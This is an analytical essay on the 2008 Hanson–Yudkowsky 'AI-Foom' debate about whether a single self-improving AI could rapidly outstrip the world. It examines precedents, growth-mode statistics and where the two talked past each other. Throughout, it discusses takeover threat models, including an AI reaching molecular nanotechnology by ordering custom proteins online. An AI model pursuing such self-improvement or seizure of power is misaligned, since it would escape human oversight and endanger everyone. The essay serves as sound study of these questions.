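# The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on a local intelligence explosion, and where the two talked past each other

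## Who debated what in 2008, and what counts as talking past

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in public about how machine intelligence would change the world. Yudkowsky thought it likely that one AI system would someday improve its own design so quickly that it would outstrip everything else within weeks, or even hours. Hanson thought this very unlikely and expected many competitors to share the gains, as they had with farming and industry. The exchange is known as the AI-Foom debate, after "foom", Yudkowsky's word for such a sudden rise.

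Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had also worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to Reason's short biography, *Robin Hanson*. Yudkowsky worked on what he called Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose final goals are reliably good for humanity however powerful it becomes. His employer is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both men wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where each called the other his "esteemed co-blogger".

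### The posts and the book

MIRI published the full text in an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson wrote 27 of the 55 chapters before the postscript, and Yudkowsky wrote 25. The other three are guest posts, two by the researcher Carl Shulman on emulations of human brains and one, "Billion Dollar Bots", by the economist James Miller. The postscript contains later material, including the transcript of a 2011 stage debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

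The debate began in June 2008, when Hanson posted about innovation and the rare occasions when growth had permanently sped up. Yudkowsky replied on 23 June, in a hurry before a flight. He argued that humans have made all their inventions with much the same brain, and that no invention so far has rebuilt it. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part, so he saw no reason to expect it to keep to past growth rates.

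Hanson replied the same day, ending the first round. He called the theory new and untested, and noted that Yudkowsky had not addressed "transition inequality", or how far the first to profit from a big innovation pull ahead of everyone else. He also doubted that they had contradicted each other yet. He was forecasting the effect of the next big innovation, whatever it turned out to be, while Yudkowsky was forecasting the effect of a self-rewriting AI, and neither had claimed that such an AI would come next.

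The main run of posts lasted from 12 November to the middle of December. It began with Hanson asking what it would take to persuade an investor that an imaginary firm, UberTool, could take over the world by using its tools to improve its tools. Hanson later counted both rounds as one debate, "from June to December 2008", in a passage reproduced in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*.

MIRI edited the ebook in ways that matter for checking who corrected whom. It kept only comments by the authors, shortened some of them, and linked to the original posts for the rest. It also made small corrections and changed at least one title. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists a 23 June post as "Optimization and the Singularity", but the ebook calls it "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". That change removes a word the two men argued over. Yudkowsky complained in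 November that Hanson used "singularity" for farming and industry as well as for self-improving AI. The chapters are also out of chronological order. The two posts of 23 June come after ten from November, and a post from February 2010 appears among those of December 2008. "AI Go Foom" is dated 10 November, although Hanson quotes in it from his own post of 18 November.

### The proposition in dispute

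The debate drew on an older idea from the statistician I. J. Good. He opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) by declaring that the survival of man depended on the early construction of such a machine. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", as quoted by Gizmodo.

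That argument covers the direction of change but not its speed, since each round of redesign might take an afternoon or a decade. It also applies equally well to one isolated machine and to a whole industry of machines whose owners trade designs. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about how fast the improvement would go and whether it would happen in one machine or across an industry.

On 18 November, in "Setting the Stage", Hanson tried to mark out the ground. He listed seven things on which he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree:

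1. Machine intelligence would have an impact, and carry a risk, with almost no precedent, and people should think about it now.
2. Programmers could get there by writing the code directly, with a few big insights and lots of small ones, or by emulating real human brains.
3. It will probably arrive within a century, though progress so far does not strongly point to the next few decades.
4. Many people talk nonsense about the subject, and the best response is to ignore them, since the opposite of nonsense may be wrong too.
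5. Mathematics and deep insights, above all from probability theory, can be powerful compared with fitting trends and drawing crude analogies.
6. Long-run historical trends tell us something about the future, but not a great deal.
7. Somebody should be working out how to make machine intelligences "friendly".

Yudkowsky disputed none of the seven in the comment MIRI printed. He wrote only that Hanson gave him too much credit, because the intelligence explosion was Good's idea. Hanson replied that he had never meant to call Yudkowsky its inventor. He found the earlier descriptions "hand-wavy" compared with economists' growth models, and wanted to know which presentation Yudkowsky thought best so he could criticise it.

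Hanson also described a modest difference between them, which was that he expected emulation to succeed before hand-coded AI and Yudkowsky expected the reverse. He thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, "suddenly and without warning", from "nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He put that chance below 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

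Someone who gives an event an 11% chance still expects it not to happen, so on these figures both men could have expected the same outcome. Still, the odds at 1% and 10% are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, which differ by a factor of eleven. That is enough to justify different plans when the event is the takeover of the world. But the 10% was Hanson's guess at a lower bound for Yudkowsky's estimate, and Yudkowsky's own wording thirteen days later was stronger. He wrote that we are "likely to see" a sudden rise of this sort, which in ordinary English means better than even. The two men were also describing slightly different events. Hanson's AI starts from almost nothing and gives no warning. Yudkowsky set neither condition, so he could consider his own version likely and Hanson's much less so.

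In "Recursive Self-Improvement", his post of 1 December, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By "FOOM" he meant that the AI would end up far smarter than anything else around and could quickly deliver technical advances that would take humans decades. These would probably include full-scale molecular nanotechnology, which means building machines molecule by molecule. He suggested the AI might get there by ordering custom proteins over the internet with a 72-hour turnaround. He explicitly excluded a "little Einstein" that lacked robot hands and could do nothing in the world.

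He didn't define "local" in that passage, and a few lines later he wrote that Hanson, unlike most critics, had objected to exactly that part. Here the word means confined to one system or project rather than spread over an industry or the world economy. The ebook's foreword omits it, describing the debate as being about whether generally intelligent AIs will be able to improve themselves "very quickly". Hanson, reasoning from earlier speedups in economic growth, thought that the next one could leave the world economy doubling every week to month, but a reader who starts with the foreword will take him for a sceptic about speed.

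### Disputes over claims, framing and words

Two people talk past each other when one answers a question the other did not ask or attacks a position the other does not hold. This is easier to spot in the 2008 posts if we first separate some kinds of dispute that look similar.

In a dispute over a claim, both sides accept the same question but answer it differently. Two travellers might disagree about whether the last train leaves at 23:10 or 23:40, which they can settle by checking the timetable. In a dispute over framing, the two sides disagree about which question, comparison or measure is the right one. When two parents are choosing a school, the mother might compare its exam results with the national average while the father looks at how much its pupils have improved since they arrived. They can agree on every figure and still disagree about where to send their child. In a dispute over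 words, the two sides agree about the facts but use a word differently. A Londoner says the dentist is on the first floor and a New Yorker says the second, but both mean one flight of stairs up. More evidence helps resolve the dispute about the train but not the one about the dentist, and it helps the parents only once they have agreed what they want the figures for.

In his 2011 article *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers offered a way to detect disputes over words. He calls a dispute about a sentence verbal when the two sides disagree about what some word in it means and the whole dispute arises from that. Because people often cannot say what they mean by a word, he bans the word rather than asking them to define it. The two sides then look for a sentence without the word that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. A sentence counts as part of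 the dispute, roughly, if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to agree about the original sentence. If the two sides find such a sentence, the dispute had some substance, and if they find none, it was probably about the word.

In the dentist example, nothing is left to argue about once the word "floor" is banned. Chalmers's own examples include Pluto, where it is hard to find any remaining disagreement without the word "planet", and a murder case, where people who may not say "murderer" can still disagree about who used the knife. When the two sides define a word differently, he gives each meaning its own label and checks whether they disagree about either. For example, one person may use "freedom" to mean the ability to do what one wants, while another uses it to mean the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices.

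Chalmers presents this as a rule of thumb. Many disputes are partly verbal, and people can disagree over the same sentence either because they use a word differently or because they dispute a fact. Banning a word can also prevent people from stating a real disagreement, as it would if the word were the only moral term in their language.

Hanson's proposition of 18 November does well on the test. He stated it without "foom", "singularity" or "intelligence explosion", and by his reckoning his and Yudkowsky's estimates still differed by a factor of ten or more. The gap would very likely remain if we also banned "powerful" and asked instead whether one machine will soon be able to overrule every government and company. So at least part of the debate was over a claim. The test can't identify a dispute over framing, however, because the two parents still disagree after they give up the words "good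 school". Hanson suspected a dispute of that sort from the start. He traced the gap to the abstractions each man relied on, meaning the ways they grouped things by some features and ignored the rest. Hanson's came from economists who study growth. He thought Yudkowsky had worked out his own, and that few other analysts had tried them.

Whether each man understood the other is a separate question. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2011), proposed a way to test such understanding, based on the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who converses with it and with a human cannot reliably tell which is which. Caplan's "ideological Turing test" measures the ability to state opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents". He proposed to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote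 on who was only pretending to be liberal. He thought the test was imperfect but considered success at it a real sign of objectivity.

The 2008 posts allow only a looser version, in which one man restates the other's view and the other accepts or rejects the restatement. That is weaker evidence than a vote among strangers, because an author may reject a fair summary that makes his argument look weak, or let a poor one pass because he is short of time. Silence in the book is weaker evidence still, because MIRI chose which comments to include and a correction may appear only on the blog. The evidence is good where one man rejected a restatement and explained what was wrong with it.

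## Which past events count as precedents

Between 12 and 20 November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about past events. Hanson wanted to know which ones an AI takeover would resemble and how they had turned out. Yudkowsky doubted that most of the events on Hanson's list resembled an AI takeover at all.

### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson began by writing in "Fund UberTool?" that one type of tool often helps people improve another, and that sometimes these links form a loop, so a whole set of tools improves together. He wrote that such bursts usually run out quickly, and counted no more than three in human history that had made a large and lasting difference to the growth rate of the world economy.

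In Hanson's hypothetical, a company called UberTool thinks it has found a set of tools that could set off another burst. It plans to sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements to itself, using them to make its own tool developers more productive until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor. Yudkowsky answered that the firm would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, but he added that farming "sets too low a standard". So from the first comment on the first post, the two disagreed about which events belonged on the list of precedents.

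The next day Hanson offered a real case. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, proposed that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools, and he led a skilled team that did this for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Hanson noted that Engelbart never claimed his team might take over the world, but asked what odds of that would have been reasonable.

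Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if the UberTool plan was unreasonable, it was reasonable to expect an AI to do the same thing.

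On 20 November Yudkowsky wrote that he found it "flabbergasting" to compare Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI. This restated Hanson's comparison poorly, because Hanson had compared the AI with a team and all its tools. Yudkowsky largely corrected this six days later in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He recalled first thinking "With a mouse?" and said that Hanson's comparison became much clearer once he had read the opening of Engelbart's 1962 paper. Engelbart had wanted computers to make their users smarter, which sounded a bit more like an UberTool.

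He then explained why Engelbart's tools had not led to runaway improvement. People do most of their thinking by processes they cannot observe, and a better text editor doesn't improve those. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing consists of struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. The gains also have to produce further gains. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, might become 50% faster when run on its own code, but only once, because the faster compiler is no better at finding improvements. Yudkowsky imagined a 50% boost to a team's productivity that led to a further 10% and then 1%. Together, those make the team about 67% more productive, which is little use against an outside world with a thousand times as many brains.

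Both men therefore thought Engelbart had no chance of taking over the world, for overlapping reasons. Hanson stressed the many small insights of a large community, and Yudkowsky stressed that a small team gets nearly all its progress from outside. They directly disagreed about whether an AI would face the same limit. Yudkowsky thought it would be different if the UberTool "was itself a mind" and could do more and more of the outside world's thinking. Engelbart's case cannot settle this, since his tools did not think, but it does show that foresight, a skilled team and a long head start are not enough to take over the world.

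### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's other precedents were far larger. His June 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity* listed four events that had each begun a new growth mode, meaning a long period of growth at a roughly steady rate. These were the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago.

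The figures behind the list came from an older paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which compiled 54 estimates of world output over two million years. For most of that time people lived close to subsistence, so economists can estimate output from population. For the period before humans, Hanson used the size of the largest animal brains, though he conceded that this doesn't translate very directly into output. The doubling times below are from his May 2000 revision. The speed-up is the old doubling time divided by the new one.

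| Growth mode | When it began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 152 times |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | about 246 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | about 144 times |

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that its speed-up would resemble one of the previous three. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing that by the previous speed-ups of 246, 152 and 144 gives doubling times of roughly 1.3, 2.2 and 2.3 weeks, which match his results apart from rounding.

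In June 2008 Hanson presented the idea to a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He gave rounder doubling times of 250,000, 900 and 15 years, and speed-ups of about 250 and 60 times. He also repeated his forecast of a doubling every week to month, but the article's figures give a slower result. Dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. His forecast roughly fits only if one starts from 6.3 years, which gives 9 to 38 days, so he may have carried that starting point over from the older paper.

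The difference matters because nobody had observed the world economy doubling every 6.3 years. Hanson's model projected that pace for after industry had fully displaced the older economy, and he estimated that this change would be only half complete in 2020.

The model combined the output *x* of an old mode and the output *y* of a new mode with the formula (*x*^a + *y*^a)^(1/a), which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, form. The number *a* sets how sharp the changeover is. When *a* is 1, the formula adds the two outputs. When it is very large, the economy switches at once to the faster mode, and when it is close to zero, the switch takes a very long time. Hanson's best-fit value of *a* was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry.

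He also tried a simple sum of four modes. It fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but it needed an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, that he found hard to interpret. Its forecast was also much wider, with a next doubling time anywhere from 0.05 years (about 18 days) to 4 years. Hanson preferred the CES model. But when he fitted both models to the data up to 1900, the four-mode sum, which left room for a next doubling time of years, predicted the twentieth century better. It gave 35-fold growth by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while the CES model gave only 22-fold. The CES model did recover almost the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, and its main error was dating the changeover to 2060.

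Hanson's forecast changed accordingly. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message from June 1998, Hanson (1998) put the next doubling time at between one month and four years. In the abstract of the December 2000 version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) measured it in days, though he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a change within a century.

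This arithmetic describes the whole economy, so it doesn't show who would gain from the next speed-up. Hanson addressed that question in *Outside View of Singularity*, where he argued that early adopters had pulled less far ahead with each transition. He had at most four transitions to go on, two of which happened before there was an economy. His reasons for the trend were that fewer generations now pass in each doubling time, people can copy a new idea without being replaced by those who had it first, and regions depend on one another more. Britain, for example, began the industrial revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe. So he expected only moderate inequality next time, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

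### Inside and outside views

Hanson called his method an outside view, a term he took from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. To estimate how long a new kitchen will take, someone taking an outside view asks how long the neighbours' kitchens took, while someone taking an inside view adds up the days for each job. The outside view is usually more accurate because people forget how often something goes wrong.

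The two men had already argued over this in 2005 on the Extropy mailing list, in a thread called *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will happen instead of checking how long similar ones took. Yudkowsky replied that a real outside view means looking up what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing". He wrote that choosing analogies to support an argument doesn't count, "even if you dress it up in statistical lingerie". Hanson's growth series falls well short of that standard, because it contains three or four transitions that differ enormously from one another.

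Yudkowsky developed the point on 18 November 2008 in *The Weak Inside View*, where he matched three kinds of forecast to three kinds of problem:

- A strong inside view works when we can predict every part precisely. Engineers can plot the path of the first moon rocket before anyone has launched one.
- An outside view works when the new case comes from a large set of cases with similar causes, as the kitchen does.
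- A weak inside view is the best we can do when the causes themselves have changed. We picture how the new process would work and draw only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments fall heavily on one side.

He put AI in the last group. His standard example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Human engineers produce that trend, so he saw no reason to expect the same pace after minds a million times faster take over the engineering. He could not put a number on the new pace, but he would be "downright indignant" if progress slowed.

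A reader whom Yudkowsky addressed as Russell disagreed, arguing that engineers already need more computing help with each generation of chips to keep up the same pace, because the easy improvements are made first. Russell added that people who bet against the graph had usually been wrong. Yudkowsky answered that ten years at a million times human speed amounts to ten million years of thought, which on Russell's view would yield chips only a hundred times faster. He did not know how to take the argument further.

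The Moore's law example did not count against Hanson's view, however, because he expected economic growth to speed up by a factor of 60 to 250 after machines could do human work, rather than continue at the old pace. Yudkowsky raised better questions later in the post, when he asked why the earlier transitions had happened, why they had been similar and whether the same causes were still at work. He also asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series stopped.

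Hanson answered only the last of these. He gave a probability of about 1/4 to 1/2 that the series would not continue roughly as it had. Such a break would be "only one or two bits of surprise", he wrote, about as surprising as getting heads on one coin toss or on two in a row. He then asked Yudkowsky for the analysis behind his own view.

### The first replicator

Yudkowsky instead offered the first molecule that copied itself as a precedent, in "The First World Takeover", posted on 19 November. Before that molecule, he wrote, the universe had produced new things by accident, and a star that burned longer than others did not pass that advantage on to the next star. The first replicator changed this because some of its copies contained errors, and some of those errors made better replicators, which then made more copies and more errors. This was the first process that searched through possible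 designs and built on earlier results.

Yudkowsky used rough numbers to separate the effect of search from the number of copies. Suppose the first replicator had 1 chance in 10^30 of forming by accident, and then made 10^10 copies. The chance of finding one would rise to 1 in 10^20, which is a big change but not the important one. If someone had replaced all early life with a few dozen modern cells, he argued, life would have advanced by billions of years even though there was less of it.

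Yudkowsky concluded that no one could have predicted the replicator by extrapolating from earlier trends, and he did not claim that he would have guessed it himself. He took this to show that a change in how the search works can break every earlier trend, and can do so from one place.

Hanson replied that he could not imagine Yudkowsky thought they disagreed about anything important in this account. He added only that life had probably begun before Earth existed. Yudkowsky said he had expected them to agree on the history but perhaps not on the "interpretation or emphasis". Hanson joked that twenty-one years of marriage had taught him not to fight about emphasis.

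Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on every fact that mattered about early life but disagreed about how much emphasis to give it. Yudkowsky thought the first replicator was the best comparison for AI, while Hanson kept comparing AI with farming and industry. The replicator shows that one small thing can determine a planet's future, but it is a poor guide to speed, since that took its descendants billions of years. It also had no competition, because, as Yudkowsky put it, nothing else in the universe "was even trying". An AI would face competition from the start, from billions of people and from firms and governments. Yudkowsky himself noted that the replicator had no outside partners to trade improvements with, and Hanson thought this lack would hold back a lone AI.

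### The hammer exchange

Yudkowsky had contrasted "surface" analogies with reasoning about "deep" causes. Later on 19 November, in "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson preferred to ask which features of a thing matter for a given purpose. To work out how hard a hammer hits, we need its length, the mass of its head and how much it recoils. To decide whether it would look good on a wall, we need its texture and colour. A hammer and a mask might have similar colours, which is relevant if we want to decorate a room but superficial if we want to know how hard the hammer is to carry. Hanson claimed that economists studying innovation and growth had identified the features that matter for machine minds, and that humans, farming and industry were alike in those features.

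Yudkowsky replied in a comment that someone could have predicted the dawn of life only by working up from the behaviour of its parts, not by comparing it with an earlier event. He added that calling humans, farming and industry "the previous major transitions" was "precisely the issue at hand".

Hanson gave a long list of ways to reason about hammers, meant to replace the choice between analogy and causal modelling. When Yudkowsky repeated that distinction without discussing the hammer, Hanson asked, "Eliezer, have I completely failed to communicate here?" The complaint was partly fair, but Yudkowsky had also challenged Hanson's grouping of past transitions. On that point, Hanson answered only that he was open to other ways of conceiving the transitions and had thought of them as sudden speed-ups in growth.

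Yudkowsky answered in full the next day. He accepted that everyone uses abstractions and asked how people arrive at them. We can predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people have, he argued, or because we know what the poison does to nerves and muscles. Both predictions rely on grouping things together, but only the one based on causes would help with a creature nobody had seen before. Hanson had said that volume and mass determine how hard a hammer is to carry. Yudkowsky replied that a thin ten-foot pin has little of either and is still awkward to carry. We notice this by picturing someone trying to fit it into a toolkit, so our understanding of causes was guiding the choice of features all along. He also objected that to use one word, "singularity", for brains, farming, industry and AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

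Hanson then gave his most useful answer so far. As he understood it, Yudkowsky's scenario involved a sudden speed-up caused by a new channel of feedback, in a system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge. Economists had studied such systems for decades. Hanson's answer described a cause, as Yudkowsky had asked, and the two could have gone on to argue about whether feedback works the same way in an economy as in a mind. MIRI printed no reply from Yudkowsky under that post. In a comment under the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions*, one reader asked both men to "stop using hammers and Socrates" and talk about the tools they were really using.

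So each man only partly took in the other's correction. They still differed over what makes an abstraction trustworthy. Hanson wanted it to have been used by many researchers on many problems, and he later demanded the same of Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky wanted evidence that the same causes were at work in the old cases and the new one. This dispute was over framing, and more facts about hammers, farms or early life would not have settled it. A later LessWrong essay, *Model Combination and Adjustment*, combined the two approaches with the rule that an outside view works best when the past cases have a similar causal structure to the new one. The rule favours Yudkowsky's test but doesn't settle whether an economy and a self-improving AI are similar enough to pass it.

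Hanson put the chance that the growth series would fail at 1/4 to 1/2, and the chance that a single AI would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful at below 1%. Even if this could happen only when the series fails, he gave it less than a 4% chance in the event of failure if he used 1/4, and less than 2% if he used 1/2. Those low numbers apply after the series has broken down, so they must come from his other reasons for thinking that gains spread. A failure of the series would not prove Yudkowsky right either, because growth might just as well slow down or speed up for everyone. The two still disagreed about how widely the gains would spread, and the growth series provides little evidence about that.

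### Later tests of the growth series

The world economy has grown more slowly than Hanson's model predicted. His formula averages the old and new growth rates at the halfway point of a changeover, so in 2020 the economy should have been doubling about every 12.5 years. But world output only doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to David Roodman's 2020 post for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. If we start from a doubling time of 20 years, a speed-up of 60 to 250 times would shorten it to between one and four months. That is several times slower than Hanson forecast, but still extraordinarily fast.

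Roodman also questioned whether there were separate modes at all. He modelled history as one continuous acceleration in which the economy doubles faster as it gets bigger. In such a model, output becomes infinite on a particular date. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next 50, the next 25 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. Hanson had tried a simple version and rejected it because its average error was 10% and it reached infinity in 2004. The comparison was a little unfair, since each of his own models had eight adjustable numbers and a simple accelerating curve needs only two or three.

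The economic doublings since AD 1 don't clearly favour either man's model. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay based on estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, puts them at about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, with the latest taking more than 20. The fall from 1,000 years to 15 looks like continuous acceleration or one slow changeover from farming to industry. The slowdown since 1975 fits neither very well.

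Ben Garfinkel criticised the case for continuous acceleration in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* (2020). He compared it with the view that the industrial revolution broke with an earlier, steadier trend, and argued that figures for the distant past are too unreliable to support a single rule for all of history. A commenter there, apparently Roodman, conceded that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may teach us no more than "hand-wavy verbal debate". Hanson also admits in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on animals, foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

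More precise data would still leave very few transitions. Brian Holtz objected in a LessWrong comment (*All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*) that two transitions in human history are too few to reveal a law. Ege Erdil replied that a forecaster needs some model, and that we can't assume today's growth rate will last forever either. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found it unclear how much weight such trends deserve.

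Recent work also casts doubt on steady doubling within a mode. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If it goes from 100 to 102 in one year, it should go to 104 in the next, so the percentage growth slowly falls. Hanson's series measures total output, which also grows when there are more people and machines, so the finding does not refute it directly. It may even support his idea of rare breaks, since Philippon (2022), applying the same model to the distant past in *Additive Growth*, found evidence of long periods in which the yearly gain stayed constant, with its size changing from one period to the next.

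## Hanson's restatements of Yudkowsky's argument

Hanson could forecast from his growth series without explaining why growth speeds up. Yudkowsky had a theory of why it does, but he published it in pieces and out of order. Hanson restated Yudkowsky's argument several times to have something definite to criticise. Yudkowsky answered three of these restatements directly and accepted none of them as written.

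### Optimization power and the two levels

Yudkowsky set out the theory on 23 June 2008 in *Optimization and the Singularity*. It starts from "optimization power", his term for the ability of a process to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. If we put a car's parts together at random, we will almost certainly not get anything that can travel, let alone anything as good as the car. The less likely a good result is by chance, the more power it takes to produce it reliably. Yudkowsky measured this power in bits. A result that turns up once in a trillion random tries takes about 40 bits, because 2^40 is about a trillion.

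Yudkowsky treated both natural selection and human intelligence as optimization processes, and he divided each into two levels. The object level contains the things being improved, such as cats and butterflies. The meta level is the process that improves them, which in biology means mutation, recombination and selection. A cat is far more complicated than the process that produced it. He thought a smart programmer designing such a process would come up with improvements like sex and cells in the first ten minutes.

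Most animal brains matter little in this history. A cat learns during its life, but what it learns is lost when it dies, and a beaver that builds dams can't work out how to build a beehive. Humans can invent almost anything and pass it on. They can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection takes hundreds of generations to do anything.

Yudkowsky's main point was that the meta level has hardly ever changed. Genes rarely alter how natural selection works, the exceptions being cells, DNA and sex. Writing and science improve how people think without changing the brain. He compared this to a search that leaps from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones. Progress speeds up, "but the jumper doesn't change its legs".

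An AI that understood its own design could improve the part of itself that does the optimizing. Yudkowsky therefore objected to graphs of progress against time, and wanted to plot the optimization power going in against the improved products coming out. In the past, the power going in stayed roughly constant for long periods. A self-rewriting AI's products would include a better optimizer, so its output would raise its input. Progress over time would then look completely different, even if a given amount of power produced as much improvement as before.

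He set a lower limit on this, saying that an AI too weak to improve itself would achieve nothing, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. As an example of a smaller change, he said he could believe that the economy would double in about seven years if people began taking drugs that each added five IQ points. He did not explain how he got that figure.

### Predictions about fossils, farming and industry

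Hanson restated the theory the same day in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*. He took it to rank innovations by how much they speed up growth:

1. A new dominant process, such as natural selection, human brains with culture, or an AI that can redesign itself.
2. An improvement to the way such a process works, such as cells, sex, writing or science.
3. An object-level invention that opens the way to others.

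Hanson argued that, on that ranking, the largest speed-ups in history should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and that cells, sex, writing and science should bring much smaller ones. He first checked this against five main events in the fossil record: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like microbes 3.5 billion years ago, single cells with a nucleus 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction perhaps 1.1 billion years ago, and many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. He thought that two of the five might belong in the second rank and none in the first, and that the arrival of human culture was far less noticeable than these events.

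Fossils are a poor test of the theory, as Hanson partly admitted. Natural selection probably began with molecules that left no fossils, so the fossil record could not show its start. One reader also objected that nothing found from before human culture resembles pottery or a particle collider.

Hanson had better data for the economy. Growth had sped up by similar amounts with humans, farming and industry, whereas the ranking implied that humans should have made by far the biggest difference. In his 1998 figures, farming brought the largest speed-up. He also doubted that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

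Yudkowsky answered that he felt "perhaps a bit overinterpreted" and that farming had not crossed his mind when he was thinking of major innovations. He then explained how it might fit. Farming fed about a hundred times as many people, though less well, so many more brains were at work. Tax collectors took the surplus crops, which led to cities and specialised jobs, and people in the cities invented writing. So he too thought that farming led to writing, and this part of Hanson's criticism was aimed at a view he did not hold.

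Yudkowsky had written that after a meta-level change "everything proceeds faster from there". In reply, Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future meta-level change to cause a speed-up if Yudkowsky had not meant that such changes caused the speed-ups we see in history.

MIRI printed no reply to this in June. Hanson's reading was reasonable, because Yudkowsky had used the theory to argue about how fast the economy would double, which is a claim about output. But Hanson's question went too far, because Yudkowsky had not said that meta-level changes and speed-ups were unrelated. Yudkowsky's account of farming described one way an object-level invention could affect the meta level.

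Hanson ended the post by arguing that an AI able to change its own meta level might lack the wisdom to do so usefully. Yudkowsky had said much the same about the chimpanzee. They agreed that an AI would need more than the ability to rewrite itself, but disagreed about how much more.

### The speed of search

Yudkowsky returned to the predictions five months later. In "The Weak Inside View", he recalled that Hanson had suggested at a conference in Oxford that they compare Yudkowsky's theory with past growth curves. The suggestion surprised Yudkowsky, because he had never thought of getting numbers out of the theory. On 21 November, in "Observing Optimization", he explained that he was trying to measure how fast a process finds and spreads useful new designs, not how much it produces.

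Yudkowsky gave the example of a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy and is 20% better at hunting. It will replace the old kind, but if the supply of prey is fixed, the land will support about 9% fewer wolves, even though evolution has produced a better hunter. Similarly, a deadlier weapon may not increase the human population. He would test whether sex sped up evolution by measuring how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change, and by checking whether species can maintain more genetic complexity.

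He pointed out that biologists also have trouble measuring progress. The evolutionary biologist George Williams had questioned whether greater complexity makes an animal more advanced, since the "lowly" liver fluke has more life stages than a frog. The effect of sex on the number of species is also hard to predict. Sex might produce more species by speeding up evolution, but interbreeding also holds a population together.

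These are good reasons not to treat output as a direct measure of discovery, but they left Yudkowsky with less evidence. Hanson commented that if the theory could not be connected to the historical record, he hoped Yudkowsky had other data. Yudkowsky replied that it depended on how much he wanted the theory to predict. Predicting a doubling time would require a close fit to the data, but he only wanted to know whether growth would fall in the "narrow range" that allows a smooth, gradual takeoff. To call that range narrow, however, he needed some idea of how much improvement a given amount of optimization power produces. His examples showed why that is hard to measure but did not provide an estimate.

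In a LessWrong discussion, *Seq Rerun Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, a reader suggested another reason why meta-level changes might not show up as sudden jumps. The further a change is from the object level, the longer its effects take to appear. A better college for teachers, for example, will not improve exam results until its graduates have taught for some years. This delay would explain why growth did not jump soon after people invented writing, but it would also make it harder to show that writing caused any later jump. The summary at the top of the same page calls Yudkowsky's view testable and its predictions apparently false, without mentioning that he had disowned those predictions.

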